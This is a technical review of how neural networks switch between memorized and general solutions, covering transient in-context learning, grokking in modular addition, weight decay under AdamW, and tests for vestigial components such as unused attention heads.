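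The upper boundary is extrapolated from the time between the two solutions, which grew roughly as (7,000 − K)⁻², where K is the number of chains. At that rate, going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains would quadruple the time. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network memorized, puts the boundary near 5,000. The boundary appears to result from limited capacity. In a reduced model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognized chain into predictions lowered the limit tenfold. Limited capacity could also explain why Carroll and colleagues' networks stayed with ridge regression, but their smaller architectures had only slightly lower thresholds.

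In both circuits, the first attention layer attends to the previous state. The memorizing circuit's second layer then averages information from the whole sequence to identify the chain, instead of searching for a match. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with one from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain. Because both circuits use the previous-state attention, it may be a reused part, though it is in the first layer and the reused part Singh and colleagues found was in the second.

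### Experiments that separate the accounts

Gibson and colleagues also changed the speed of learning without changing what the network could compute. They slowed learning of the induction circuit by scaling down the gradient for previous-state attention, and the number of chains at the lower boundary roughly doubled. Scaling the gradient does not change the loss or complexity of any solution, so a comparison of free energies would predict no shift. In a second experiment, they told the network which chain it was seeing, and the boundary rose tenfold. This result is less decisive because the extra information makes memorization simpler as well as faster.

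| Change to training | Prediction from loss and complexity | Prediction from Nguyen and Reddy's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only the general circuit | No shift in the boundary | The general circuit needs more diverse data to form first | The boundary roughly doubled (Gibson and colleagues) |
| Train without a weight penalty | The general solution still gives way if memorization has lower loss | The general solution stays | It gave way (Carroll and colleagues) |
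| Remove memorization's advantage in loss | The general solution stays if it is simpler | It stays unless a weight penalty removes it | ICL stayed (Singh and colleagues' identical drawings) |

Experiments on Markov chains show that learning speed affects which solution forms first, but its effect on the later switch is less clear. To test this effect, researchers could let the induction circuit form and then scale down the gradient only for weights that the memorizing circuit alone uses, such as those of the second MLP. This should delay the switch if learning speed determines its timing, but not if the number of samples and the two solutions' loss and complexity do. Carroll and colleagues' broader idea that complexity shapes the paths of gradient descent is not yet precise enough to predict either result.

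### Why grokking runs the other way

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Transient ridge goes the other way, from a general solution to a memorized one.

Differences in learning speed may explain why some networks memorize first and others generalize first. A network can memorize a small, fixed set of examples quickly, while a general algorithm may need several parts to develop together. In the regression and Markov-chain experiments, networks take longer to memorize many tasks than to learn a method that works for all of them. Gibson and colleagues found that memorization came first in the Markov-chain experiments too when they used fewer than about 94 chains.

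Which solution the network ends with depends on how much memorization lowers the loss. In the regression task, the memorized tasks recur in new sequences, so knowing them lowers the loss on every batch. In grokking, both solutions fit the training examples about equally well, so further memorization barely helps and the simpler solution can replace the memorized one. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off, in which complexity rises as the loss falls, does not cover grokking, although smaller terms omitted from the free-energy formula might.

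Weight decay can favour either the general mechanism or memorization. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, a heavy penalty on the attention head removes the general mechanism once memorization has made it unnecessary. In grokking, the penalty usually applies to all the weights. According to a leading explanation, circuit efficiency, the general mechanism produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it over memorization.

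## The removal of memorization after grokking

Researchers often study grokking in networks that learn modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number P. With P = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. There are only P × P possible inputs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. The training set contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

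### A table and an algorithm

A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing their answers. This doesn't help on unseen pairs and can reduce accuracy on them, because the weights that store the memorized answers also produce arbitrary outputs for pairs outside the training set.

The general algorithm places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a gets the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/P and the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and a total that passes a full turn ends up at the position of its remainder. For 5 + 4 with P = 7 and k = 1, it works like this:

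1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. These are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb). This gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22. A similar identity gives a sine of 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of the angle for 2.
3. Each candidate answer c gets the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 2.

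With a single frequency, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 come close. Other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle, so adding their logits widens the gap:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
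| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The sine and cosine waves are called Fourier components. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of the five matching cosine terms explained 95 percent of the variation in the logits. Removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

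They inferred the table's presence from what the network could do without the key frequencies, rather than reading it from the weights in the same way.

### Three stages of training

Two measurements track the mechanisms separately during training. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the researchers remove the key frequencies from the logits, so it is low when the table alone can produce the correct answers. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies and a constant, so it is low when the algorithm alone can produce them.

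| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the network shifts from relying on the memorized table to relying on the algorithm. The sum of the squared weights falls during this stage and faster during cleanup, so Nanda and colleagues link both stages to weight decay.

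A gradual change inside the network can produce the sudden improvement on unseen pairs. As the memorized table's weights shrink, they eventually add less to a wrong answer's logit than the algorithm adds to the right answer's, and the network's answer changes to the right one.

The excluded loss levels off at about epoch 9,400, which suggests that the table no longer helped much on the training pairs by the time cleanup began. Its weights may therefore have been close to vestigial for part of the next few thousand epochs, although they still worsened answers to unseen pairs. Computing the restricted loss on the training pairs alone would test this, because it removes the table and keeps the algorithm.

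*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the experiment to other groups. A group is a set of operations that combine to give operations in the same set. One example is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, since one rearrangement followed by another is also a rearrangement. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must give their combination, ab. The researchers trained networks on these rearrangements from 50 random starting points, and the networks consistently grokked.

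The algorithm they found represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices for a and b. It scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for abc⁻¹. This sum is largest when c equals ab. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the circle algorithm is a special case.

In the main run, the network learned one set of matrices at about epoch 250 and another at about epoch 50,000. The first records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, while the second distinguishes the rearrangements from one another. Part of a general solution can be in place long before the network can use it to answer unseen inputs. Which matrices the network learned, and in what order, varied between runs.

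### Why the table gives way

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay favours the algorithm over the memorized table because the algorithm is the more efficient circuit. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits for the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Even when every training answer is right, larger logits lower the loss further by raising the probability the network gives those answers, so training keeps strengthening the circuit that produces them with the smallest weight norm.

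The delay depends on how quickly each circuit is learned as well as on efficiency. In a simulation with two circuits of adjustable strength, Varma and colleagues saw grokking when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits were learned equally fast, the loss on unseen data fell along with the training loss.

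A table needs a larger weight norm as the training set grows, but the circle algorithm doesn't, since it already covers any new pair. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which only a table can fit, and others on large datasets. In the second group, the circle algorithm accounted for more than 95 percent of the size of the logits. For equally large logits, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm on larger datasets, while the norm of the second group did not depend on dataset size. The norm needed also varied considerably with the random starting weights.

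There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the algorithm on datasets larger than this and the table on smaller ones. The strength of the decay should affect how long the change takes but not which circuit it favours.

### When memorization returns

From this account, Varma and colleagues predicted a reversal they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full dataset until the networks learned the general solution, then continued training on a small part of the same data. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. A specialized method had replaced the general one, as happens when in-context learning fades. Accuracy dropped sharply at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, and they saw the same pattern on other tasks.

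The return of memorization doesn't show that an old table had survived, because gradient descent can build one from scratch, as it does at the start of ordinary training. These networks may never have had an earlier table. They first trained on every pair, and Nanda and colleagues found that, with enough data, the losses on training and unseen pairs fall together, without a separate period of memorization.

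To test whether memorization leaves a trace, researchers could have a network memorize some random labels, wait until weight decay had removed them, and then train one copy on the same labels and another on new ones. If the first copy learned faster, some of the original memorization had probably remained.

### What remains after cleanup

When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the finished network's logits, the loss fell by 70 percent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Something outside the algorithm was therefore still making the output slightly worse. Chughtai and colleagues also saw the loss fall by 70 percent when they kept only the parts of the logits that their algorithm predicted.

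This remainder might not come from the table. The MLP approximates the multiplications in step 2 and produces unneeded waves as it does so. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the MLP's output that carry the sine and cosine of the sum, the loss fell by 77 percent. Some of the discarded parts had the key frequencies, so they look like by-products of the algorithm. Remains of the table should favour the right answer only on the pairs the network once memorized, so comparing those pairs with the others could distinguish the two explanations.

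Another possible leftover is in the embedding, which has substantial weight at six frequencies, although later layers make significant use of only five. The sixth might have been part of an earlier version of the algorithm, or it might never have helped. Earlier checkpoints could show which is true. Weight decay in this run was strong enough to erase a component with no gradient long before the end of training, so the sixth frequency probably still has some small effect on the loss.

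In theory, training can either remove the table completely or only weaken it. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, the outcome depends on κ, which describes how steeply a circuit's output grows with its weights. If doubling all the weights doubles the output, κ is 1, and if it multiplies the output by eight, κ is 3. When the two circuits use separate weights, the penalty from weight decay is proportional to

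P_G² · g^(2/κ) + P_M² · m^(2/κ)

where g and m are the strengths of the general and memorizing circuits, and P_G and P_M are the norms they need at strength 1. Suppose P_G is 1, P_M is 2, and the strengths must add up to 5. With κ = 1, giving everything to the general circuit costs 25, while a split of 4 and 1 costs only 20, so some of the table stays. With κ = 3, the same options cost about 2.9 and 6.5, so the table disappears.

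Signals in a transformer pass through several layers of weights, which suggests a high κ and complete removal. But Varma and colleagues also found networks that mixed the memorizing and generalizing circuits. Of 200 runs with datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, 83 percent in one case. Other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully, so some of the mixtures may have been unfinished transitions.

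Pruning can also continue long after a network generalizes. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between the connected points of a graph, to compute shortest distances. They penalized the absolute size of the weights, which favours solutions with few connections. By the end of training, a circuit of 10 of the network's 18,240 connections did the computation. The full network had generalized much earlier, when those 10 connections could not yet do so alone. They conclude that training seems to have pruned the small circuit out of a larger one.

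If the small circuit did not yet work without the surplus connections during that interval, at least some of them were still contributing, so not all were vestigial.

### Memorization that is still in use

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the possible pairs for P = 97, after replacing 35 percent of the training labels with random ones. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them. Without weight decay or any other explicit regularization, the network fitted nearly all the random labels and also answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

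The researchers then scored each neuron by how strongly its weights concentrate on a single frequency, and the neurons fell into two groups. When they removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, the network could no longer answer unseen pairs correctly but still reproduced the corrupted labels.

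The memorizing neurons in this network still lower the training loss by storing labels, which is presumably why they formed, so they are not vestigial on the training data. They would look vestigial in a test that left out the inputs they help with, as would the hypothetical head that helps on one token in a million. If the experimenters corrected the labels partway through training, they could use later checkpoints to see whether the neurons persisted after losing this function.

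Pruning whole neurons doesn't always separate the mechanisms so well. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with up to 80 percent of the training labels wrong. With 80 percent wrong, the unmodified networks often did poorly on unseen pairs. But when they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on unseen pairs became nearly perfect. The discarded parts could still reproduce many of the wrong labels. Keeping only the best neurons helped much less.

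Here the rule and the memorized labels share neurons. A leftover mechanism could likewise be one component of a neuron's weights, which a search that removes whole neurons would miss. Liu and Lu also improved networks trained on correct labels by keeping only the strongest frequencies, so even networks that never had to store wrong labels can contain parts that make their answers slightly worse. Their method depends on knowing that the task has a Fourier solution, and the outputs of the two separated parts don't add up exactly to the original network's output.

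Doshi and colleagues also studied how regularization affects the memorizing neurons. With enough weight decay, the network first fitted the corrupted labels and later stopped reproducing them. Its training accuracy fell to about 65 percent because it now gave the correct answers to the corrupted examples. Almost all its neurons were periodic by the end, so weight decay seems to have converted the memorizing neurons to the general algorithm. Dropout, which disables random neurons during training, had a similar effect.

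Batch normalization instead multiplies each neuron's output by a learned factor. The less periodic neurons remained even when the network no longer reproduced the corrupted labels, but their factors were smaller. These neurons are stronger candidates for vestiges than the small remainder in Nanda and colleagues' network. But low periodicity doesn't prove that a neuron ever stored labels, because random starting weights aren't periodic either. Researchers could raise the factors again to test whether the network still stores the corrupted labels.

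### The disputed role of weight decay

The idea that weight decay cleans up memorization combines three claims. Weight decay might be necessary for finding the general algorithm, for removing the memorized answers, or for keeping memorization from returning, and recent experiments have different implications for each.

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization, and they took much longer to grok when the decay was weaker. Musat (2025) gives a theoretical reason in *The Geometry of Grokking*. Once a network fits its training data, training with very weak decay approximately follows the path that reduces the weight norm fastest while keeping the training loss near zero. The proof assumes smooth networks, squared-error loss and infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with small modular addition networks, the updates matched the predicted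 direction best during grokking.

Musat illustrates the idea with a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly reach about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 8 for 5 + 4. Weight decay then moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), where the model can add any two numbers, and their squared norm falls from 4 to 2. Nothing is left over because the same two weights that held the memorized answer now hold the rule. The conversion of neurons that Doshi and colleagues observed may be a larger version of this process.

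Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue in *When Data Falls Short* that their experiments refute the claim that weight decay removes memorization. Their networks generalized without weight decay while the weight norm rose. But these networks learned addition modulo 107 while being trained to match the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. Without the teacher, a network trained on 30 percent of the input pairs with no weight decay did not grok within 15,000 steps.

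The result shows that a network can reach a general solution without weight decay or a falling norm if a teacher guides it. It is weaker evidence about cleanup, because the teacher may have led the network to the general solution before it memorized many training examples, and we can't tell from the total norm whether a memorizing part was growing or shrinking.

Grokking without a teacher or weight decay is a more serious problem for the efficiency account. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that others had already observed it, though it is slower and often harder to produce. They conclude that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, but more weakly. Doshi and colleagues' networks also learned the rule without explicit regularization, but they kept the neurons that had memorized labels until the researchers added weight decay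 or dropout. Weight decay does not target memorization specifically, and when it was set very high, the networks learned the rule and then lost it too as their weights shrank towards zero.

In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) tested whether the general solution needs weight decay after it has formed. The networks had to give the nesting depth at each position in a sequence of brackets, and none grokked without weight decay. Xu then continued training from a checkpoint that had already grokked, with different amounts of decay. With decay switched off, the weight norm was 40.4 instead of 15.3, but accuracy on unseen sequences was only slightly lower, at 0.973 instead of 0.982.

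Xu concludes that weight decay drives compression rather than generalization. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that these networks needed weight decay to reach the general solution but could largely keep it after weight decay was turned off. Some memorization may have returned at that point, because attention became less uniform, and the networks that only memorized typically had sharply position-specific attention. Xu did not directly test whether the memorized table had returned.

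In the same experiment, a linear probe became worse at reading the depth from the network's internal vectors as training continued with weight decay, but a small neural network used as a probe still read it almost perfectly. Weight decay had changed how the network stored the depth without deleting it. So when a linear probe can no longer find a memorized answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is gone.

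Generalization can collapse after grokking in very long runs. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm kept growing, and its accuracy on new images peaked at about 1 million steps. That accuracy then fell to about 50 percent in the run they plot, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Test accuracy also fell in a transformer trained on modular addition, from 97 to 68 percent on average. Both figures are well above chance, although Prakash and Martin describe the collapse as a return to chance.

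The digit network's late memorization looks different from its early memorization. Before the network generalized, the strongest pattern in its first layer resembled noise, but after the collapse it resembled a digit. Prakash and Martin interpret this as memorization of particular training images. If they are right, the network learned something new, and the collapse isn't evidence that the early memorization had survived. With a small amount of weight decay, accuracy dipped only slightly after its peak and then stayed high for a long time. The network could generalize without weight decay, but needed it to avoid most of the later collapse.

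## How long an unused part can survive in the weights

Weight decay helps remove memorized answers after grokking, but it does not remove every unused part of every network. How much of an old mechanism remains depends on the strength of the decay, the learning rate, the number of steps since the mechanism stopped helping, and whether gradient noise has overwritten it.

### Weights as an average of past updates

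Most large language models train with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that scales the steps separately for each weight. It divides a weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its gradients, and it applies weight decay as a separate shrinkage:

w_t = (1 − η_t·λ) · w_(t−1) − η_t · m_t / (√v_t + δ)

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, λ is now the weight decay, m_t is a running average of the gradient, v_t is a running average of the squared gradient, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

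Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, pointed out that AdamW's update rule makes each weight a moving average of its own past updates. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, and then adds a new update. The weight therefore mostly reflects the last 1/(ηλ) steps, a number they call the timescale.

The learning rate usually changes during training, and Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, extended the formula to cover that. Write the update at step i as x_i = −m_i / (λ(√v_i + δ)). In a run of T steps, its coefficient in the final weight is

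c_i = η_i·λ · (1 − η_(i+1)·λ) · (1 − η_(i+2)·λ) · … · (1 − η_T·λ)

The factor η_i·λ is the share with which the update enters, and the remaining factors are the shrinkage at every later step. Since ηλ is tiny, their product is close to

exp(−λ · (sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps))

The same expression gives the fraction of an old weight that survives if it receives no further gradient.

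### Shrinkage without a gradient

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the decay timescale is 1/(ηλ), or about 33,333 steps. An unused weight loses half its size in about 23,100 steps, and about 5 percent is left after 100,000 steps.

If the learning rate instead falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over those 100,000 steps, its average is half as large and 22 percent of the unused part is left. A part that stops receiving a gradient halfway through this run keeps 69 percent, because most of the shrinkage happens while the learning rate is high. *Straight to Zero* recommends this linear schedule for its lower loss, but the schedule also preserves more of what the network learned early. With AdamC, an Adam variant that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) analyses, the same schedule would leave 37 percent, because the shrinkage at each step depends on the square of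 the learning rate.

An attention head fades faster than its individual weights. Its attention scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices, and its output depends on the product of its value and output matrices. If both matrices in a product shrink to a fraction s of their original size, the product shrinks to s², so it decays at twice the exponential rate. At the end of the linear schedule, each matrix is at 22 percent of its original size and the product is at 5 percent. Suppose the head originally scored the right word 8 points above another word, which gave the right word about 3,000 times as much attention. After the decay, the difference is 0.4 points, and the right word gets 1.5 times as much attention.

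The head has then lost its function, but uniform shrinkage doesn't change the relative sizes of the weights in its matrices. A researcher could recover the old behaviour by scaling the matrices back up. Some architectures normalize queries and keys to a fixed size before comparing them, so the attention pattern would survive the shrinkage without rescaling.

### How noise overwrites a remnant

These figures assume a gradient of exactly zero, which is rare. It occurs, for example, in the input embedding of a token that no longer appears in the training data, provided that the output layer has its own separate matrix. The gradient of a typical unused part averages zero over many batches, but each batch still moves the weights slightly in an arbitrary direction.

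Under plain gradient descent, tiny gradients cause tiny changes. Adam and AdamW divide by the typical gradient size, so a weight whose gradients are all around 0.000001 can move about as fast as one whose gradients are a thousand times larger. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out what happens under AdamW if the gradients are pure noise. For a group of C weights and a constant learning rate, the expected squared norm after t steps is approximately

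‖w_0‖² · (1 − ηλ)^(2t) + (ηC / 2λ) · (1 − (1 − ηλ)^(2t))

The first term is what remains of the old weights, and the second is accumulated noise. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the noise levels off at a typical size of √(η/2λ), or about 0.039 per weight. If the old weights had a typical size of 0.04, the noise is as large as what remains of them after roughly 12,000 steps, well before decay alone would have halved them. After 100,000 steps, the old pattern has shrunk to 0.002, while the noise is about 0.039.

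Even then, in a matrix with a million entries, the correlation with the old checkpoint would be about 0.05, compared with about 0.001 by chance. Comparing checkpoints could therefore detect a trace that no longer computes anything. Because of the noise, a head can also have large weights without ever having had a function.

Switching off weight decay doesn't protect the old pattern from noise. Without decay, the noise grows as η√t and reaches 0.095 after 100,000 steps at this learning rate, more than twice the size of the old weights.

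The noise formula is more accurate for some networks than for others. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) reports a typical weight of 0.066 after 5,000 steps in a small model with the architecture of Pythia-70M. The formula, adjusted for the learning-rate schedule, gives about 0.07. For the published Pythia-70M, which used far larger batches, the formula gives about 0.14 at step 30,000, while Ding's fit to the actual weights implies about 0.04. The gap may arise because the gradient corrects random changes to weights that are in use, and nothing would correct them in an unused part. It is therefore unclear whether remnants in large runs disappear at the full predicted rate or more slowly.

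Ding also separated the forces that change the total squared weight. Weight decay made up 2 percent of these forces early in the small run and 49 percent at the end, when it nearly balanced the growth caused by the gradients. Ding attributes most of that growth to the learning signal, because the updates point along the existing weights. But Adam spreads each gradient over several steps, so even random updates partly repeat the direction of earlier ones. In Kosson and colleagues' noise model with the same settings, this repetition would account for about 95 percent of the growth. So a weight that keeps its size despite decay is not necessarily useful.

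The constant δ limits the amplification. If a weight's gradients are typically about 10⁻⁷ in size, a δ of 10⁻⁵ reduces its steps to about 1 percent of full size, while a δ of 10⁻⁸ leaves them at 91 percent. *OLMoE* (2024) notes that the first OLMo models used 10⁻⁵ and reports better performance with 10⁻⁸. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same change for OLMo 2. The older setting would have protected remnants with very small gradients from being overwritten.

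### Why a fully converged network has no idle part

So far, this section has covered how quickly an unused part disappears. A separate argument, derived here rather than taken from the literature, is about what can remain once training has completely settled.

Start with L2 regularization, the penalty that preserved in-context learning in some of the Omniglot experiments. Training minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

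where θ is the list of all the weights and L is the ordinary training loss. At a minimum, or at any other stationary point, the gradient of this sum is zero, so

∇L(θ) = −λθ

Now shrink only the weights θ_P of some part P by a small fraction ε. The weights change by −εθ_P, and the loss changes by approximately the gradient times that change:

ΔL ≈ (−λθ_P) · (−εθ_P) = ελ · ‖θ_P‖²

This is positive unless all the weights in P are zero, so every nonzero part lowers the training loss at least slightly. If shrinking a part did not raise the training loss, the penalty would still be shrinking it and training would not have settled. With λ = 0.0001 and a squared norm of 50, for example, shrinking the part by 1 percent raises the loss by 0.00005 nats.

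P can still be vestigial relative to an old function under this result, because it may now contribute in some other way. The result also applies only to slight shrinkage of P and to the training data. Removing P completely could have little effect if another part takes over, and P could still worsen answers to unseen inputs.

AdamW needs a modified version. As *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains, an L2 penalty passes through Adam's averaging and scaling along with the rest of the gradient, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights directly. If an AdamW run settles so that the two parts of its update balance on average, the gradient of each weight w_k is about −λ·w_k·(√v_k + δ), and shrinking P by the fraction ε raises the loss by about

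ελ · Σ w_k² · (√v_k + δ)

where the sum runs over the weights in P. This is still positive, but it can be extremely small. With λ = 0.1, the same squared norm of 50 and typical gradients of 10⁻⁶, shrinking the part by 1 percent costs only 0.00000005 nats. AdamW can thus maintain parts that contribute almost nothing, even before noise comes in.

Real networks depart from the assumptions in several ways, and each of them allows unused parts to last:

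- Without weight decay, a settled network only needs ∇L = 0, and an idle part meets that condition at any size.
- Developers often exempt some weights from decay. Kosson and colleagues describe it as common to decay only the weight vectors and not, for example, the biases. OLMo 2 exempts the token embeddings because decay made them very small, which enlarged the gradients in early layers and made training less stable.
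- Training may stop long before the network settles.
- Near the end of many runs the learning rate approaches zero, which stops the shrinkage along with the learning.

A different kind of exception arises when parts depend on each other. In the invented example of a head that adds 2 to a logit and an MLP that subtracts 2, the gradient keeps the head from shrinking even though the two contributions cancel. If both can shrink together, the pair cannot survive in a settled network, because shrinking them would reduce the penalty while their contributions still cancelled. The pair can survive if the MLP's −2 is a side effect of weights it needs for something else.

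If normalization rescales a layer's output so that shrinking all its weights together leaves the loss unchanged, the stationary-point condition can hold only if those weights are zero. In practice, the weights shrink until gradient updates increase their size as fast as weight decay reduces it.

### Decay in training runs with public checkpoints

The two families of open models that researchers most often use for this work lie at opposite extremes. *Pythia* (2023) lists the optimizer as Adam with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that falls to a tenth of its peak. The peak ranges from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest, according to EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b* model card. The figures below apply only if Pythia's weight decay shrinks the weights directly, as in AdamW, which is how Ding treats it, and not if it is an L2 penalty inside Adam.

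The first OLMo models used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 on every weight. *OLMo* (2024) describes a linear fall in the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, while *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives a cosine fall over 2 trillion tokens for the billion-weight model. The average learning rate after warm-up is 55 percent of the peak under both schedules. For OLMo-2-1B, *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) gives a weight decay of 0.1 on all weights, including biases and normalization weights, except the embeddings.

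The last column shows how much of a weight would remain at the end if it received no gradient from the first step onwards.

| Model | Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Steps | Timescale at the peak | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.001 | 0.01 | 143,000 | 100,000 | 46% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 143,000 | 167,000 | 62% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 143,000 | 333,000 | 79% |
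| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00012 | 0.01 | 143,000 | 833,000 | 91% |
| OLMo-1B | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 477,000 | 25,000 | 0.003% |
| OLMo-2-1B, main stage | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 1,907,359 | 25,000 | about 10⁻²² of the weight |

In the Pythia models, weight decay barely shrinks an unused part. The heads that dropped out of the induction circuit in Pythia-1B could still contain most of their old matrices, unless noise or new learning has overwritten them. In OLMo-2-1B, any weight subject to decay that has had no gradient since the first half of training has shrunk to effectively zero. An unused weight keeps at least 5 percent of its value at the end of the main stage only if it lost its gradient within about the last 300,000 steps.

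The timescale can also stand in for Griffiths's evolutionarily significant period, which must be long enough for a useless trait to regress. It is about 1 percent of the main stage for OLMo-2-1B at its peak learning rate, but more than twice the length of the whole run for Pythia-1B. By Griffiths's rule, no part of Pythia-1B has had time to become a vestige. Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale is a roughly constant number of passes through the data, so weight decay should become weaker as datasets grow. If developers follow this advice, unused parts would last for a similar share of training however long the run is.

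Weight decay also weakens in the later stages of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes runs that continue from the end of OLMo 2 1B's main stage. In the next stage, the learning rate falls linearly from about 0.000074 to zero over 23,842 updates, so decay would leave an unused weight at 91 percent of its size. Fine-tuning on example conversations then uses no weight decay, and the final reinforcement-learning stage uses a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0000005. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports a linear fall in the learning rate in the stages after pretraining, and no decay on embeddings. A part that helps predict web pages but has no use in conversations could therefore lose its function during fine-tuning and remain almost at full size in the finished model.

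## Candidate vestiges in trained networks and how to test them

Some trained networks probably contain vestiges, because unused parts can stay in the weights for a long time. Researchers have found several parts that resemble vestiges in image classifiers and language models. The evidence usually shows either that a part mattered earlier in training or that it matters little now, but not both.

### Four tests for a vestige

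Suppose a researcher suspects that a head in a finished language model is vestigial relative to copying repeated text. Four tests would provide the evidence:

1. Ablate the head at earlier checkpoints. At some of them, this should raise the loss on repeated text more than ablating random heads from the same layer does. The head's matrices should also still resemble those from that period.
2. Ablate the head in the finished model on a broad sample of the training data. Predictions on repeated text should not get worse. If other predictions do, the head has another use.
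3. Disable the heads that now copy repeated text, then ablate the suspected head as well. The extra ablation should do no further harm.
4. Go back to a checkpoint from before the head formed and retrain with copying blocked. The head should not form.

If a head helps on only one token in a million, the second test needs a sample of about three million tokens to have a 95 percent chance of including even one such token.

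Researchers can tell a vestige from a backup by ablating the suspected head together with the heads that now do the copying. Suppose the loss on repeated text is 2.0. Ablating the suspected head alone doesn't change it, and ablating the current copying heads raises it to 2.1. If ablating them all raises the loss to 2.6, the suspected head is a backup. If the loss stays at 2.1, the head remains a candidate vestige. Researchers have to know which heads do the copying, because an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. In a model with 384 heads, a given head has 383 possible partners but 73,153 possible pairs of partners.

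If the researcher cuts off the head's entire output during retraining, the head cannot affect the loss, so it receives no gradient and cannot learn any function. The intervention has to block only the suspected function, for example by removing repeated text from the training data. The rerun should also start from the same initial weights, since the same function often develops in different heads when the initial weights differ.

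### Self-repair and backup heads

When researchers ablate a component, later components receive different inputs and may compensate without further training. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important component look minor. Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and backup heads restore 70 percent of that contribution when it is removed, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. Ablating the main head then lowers the logit by only 0.9.

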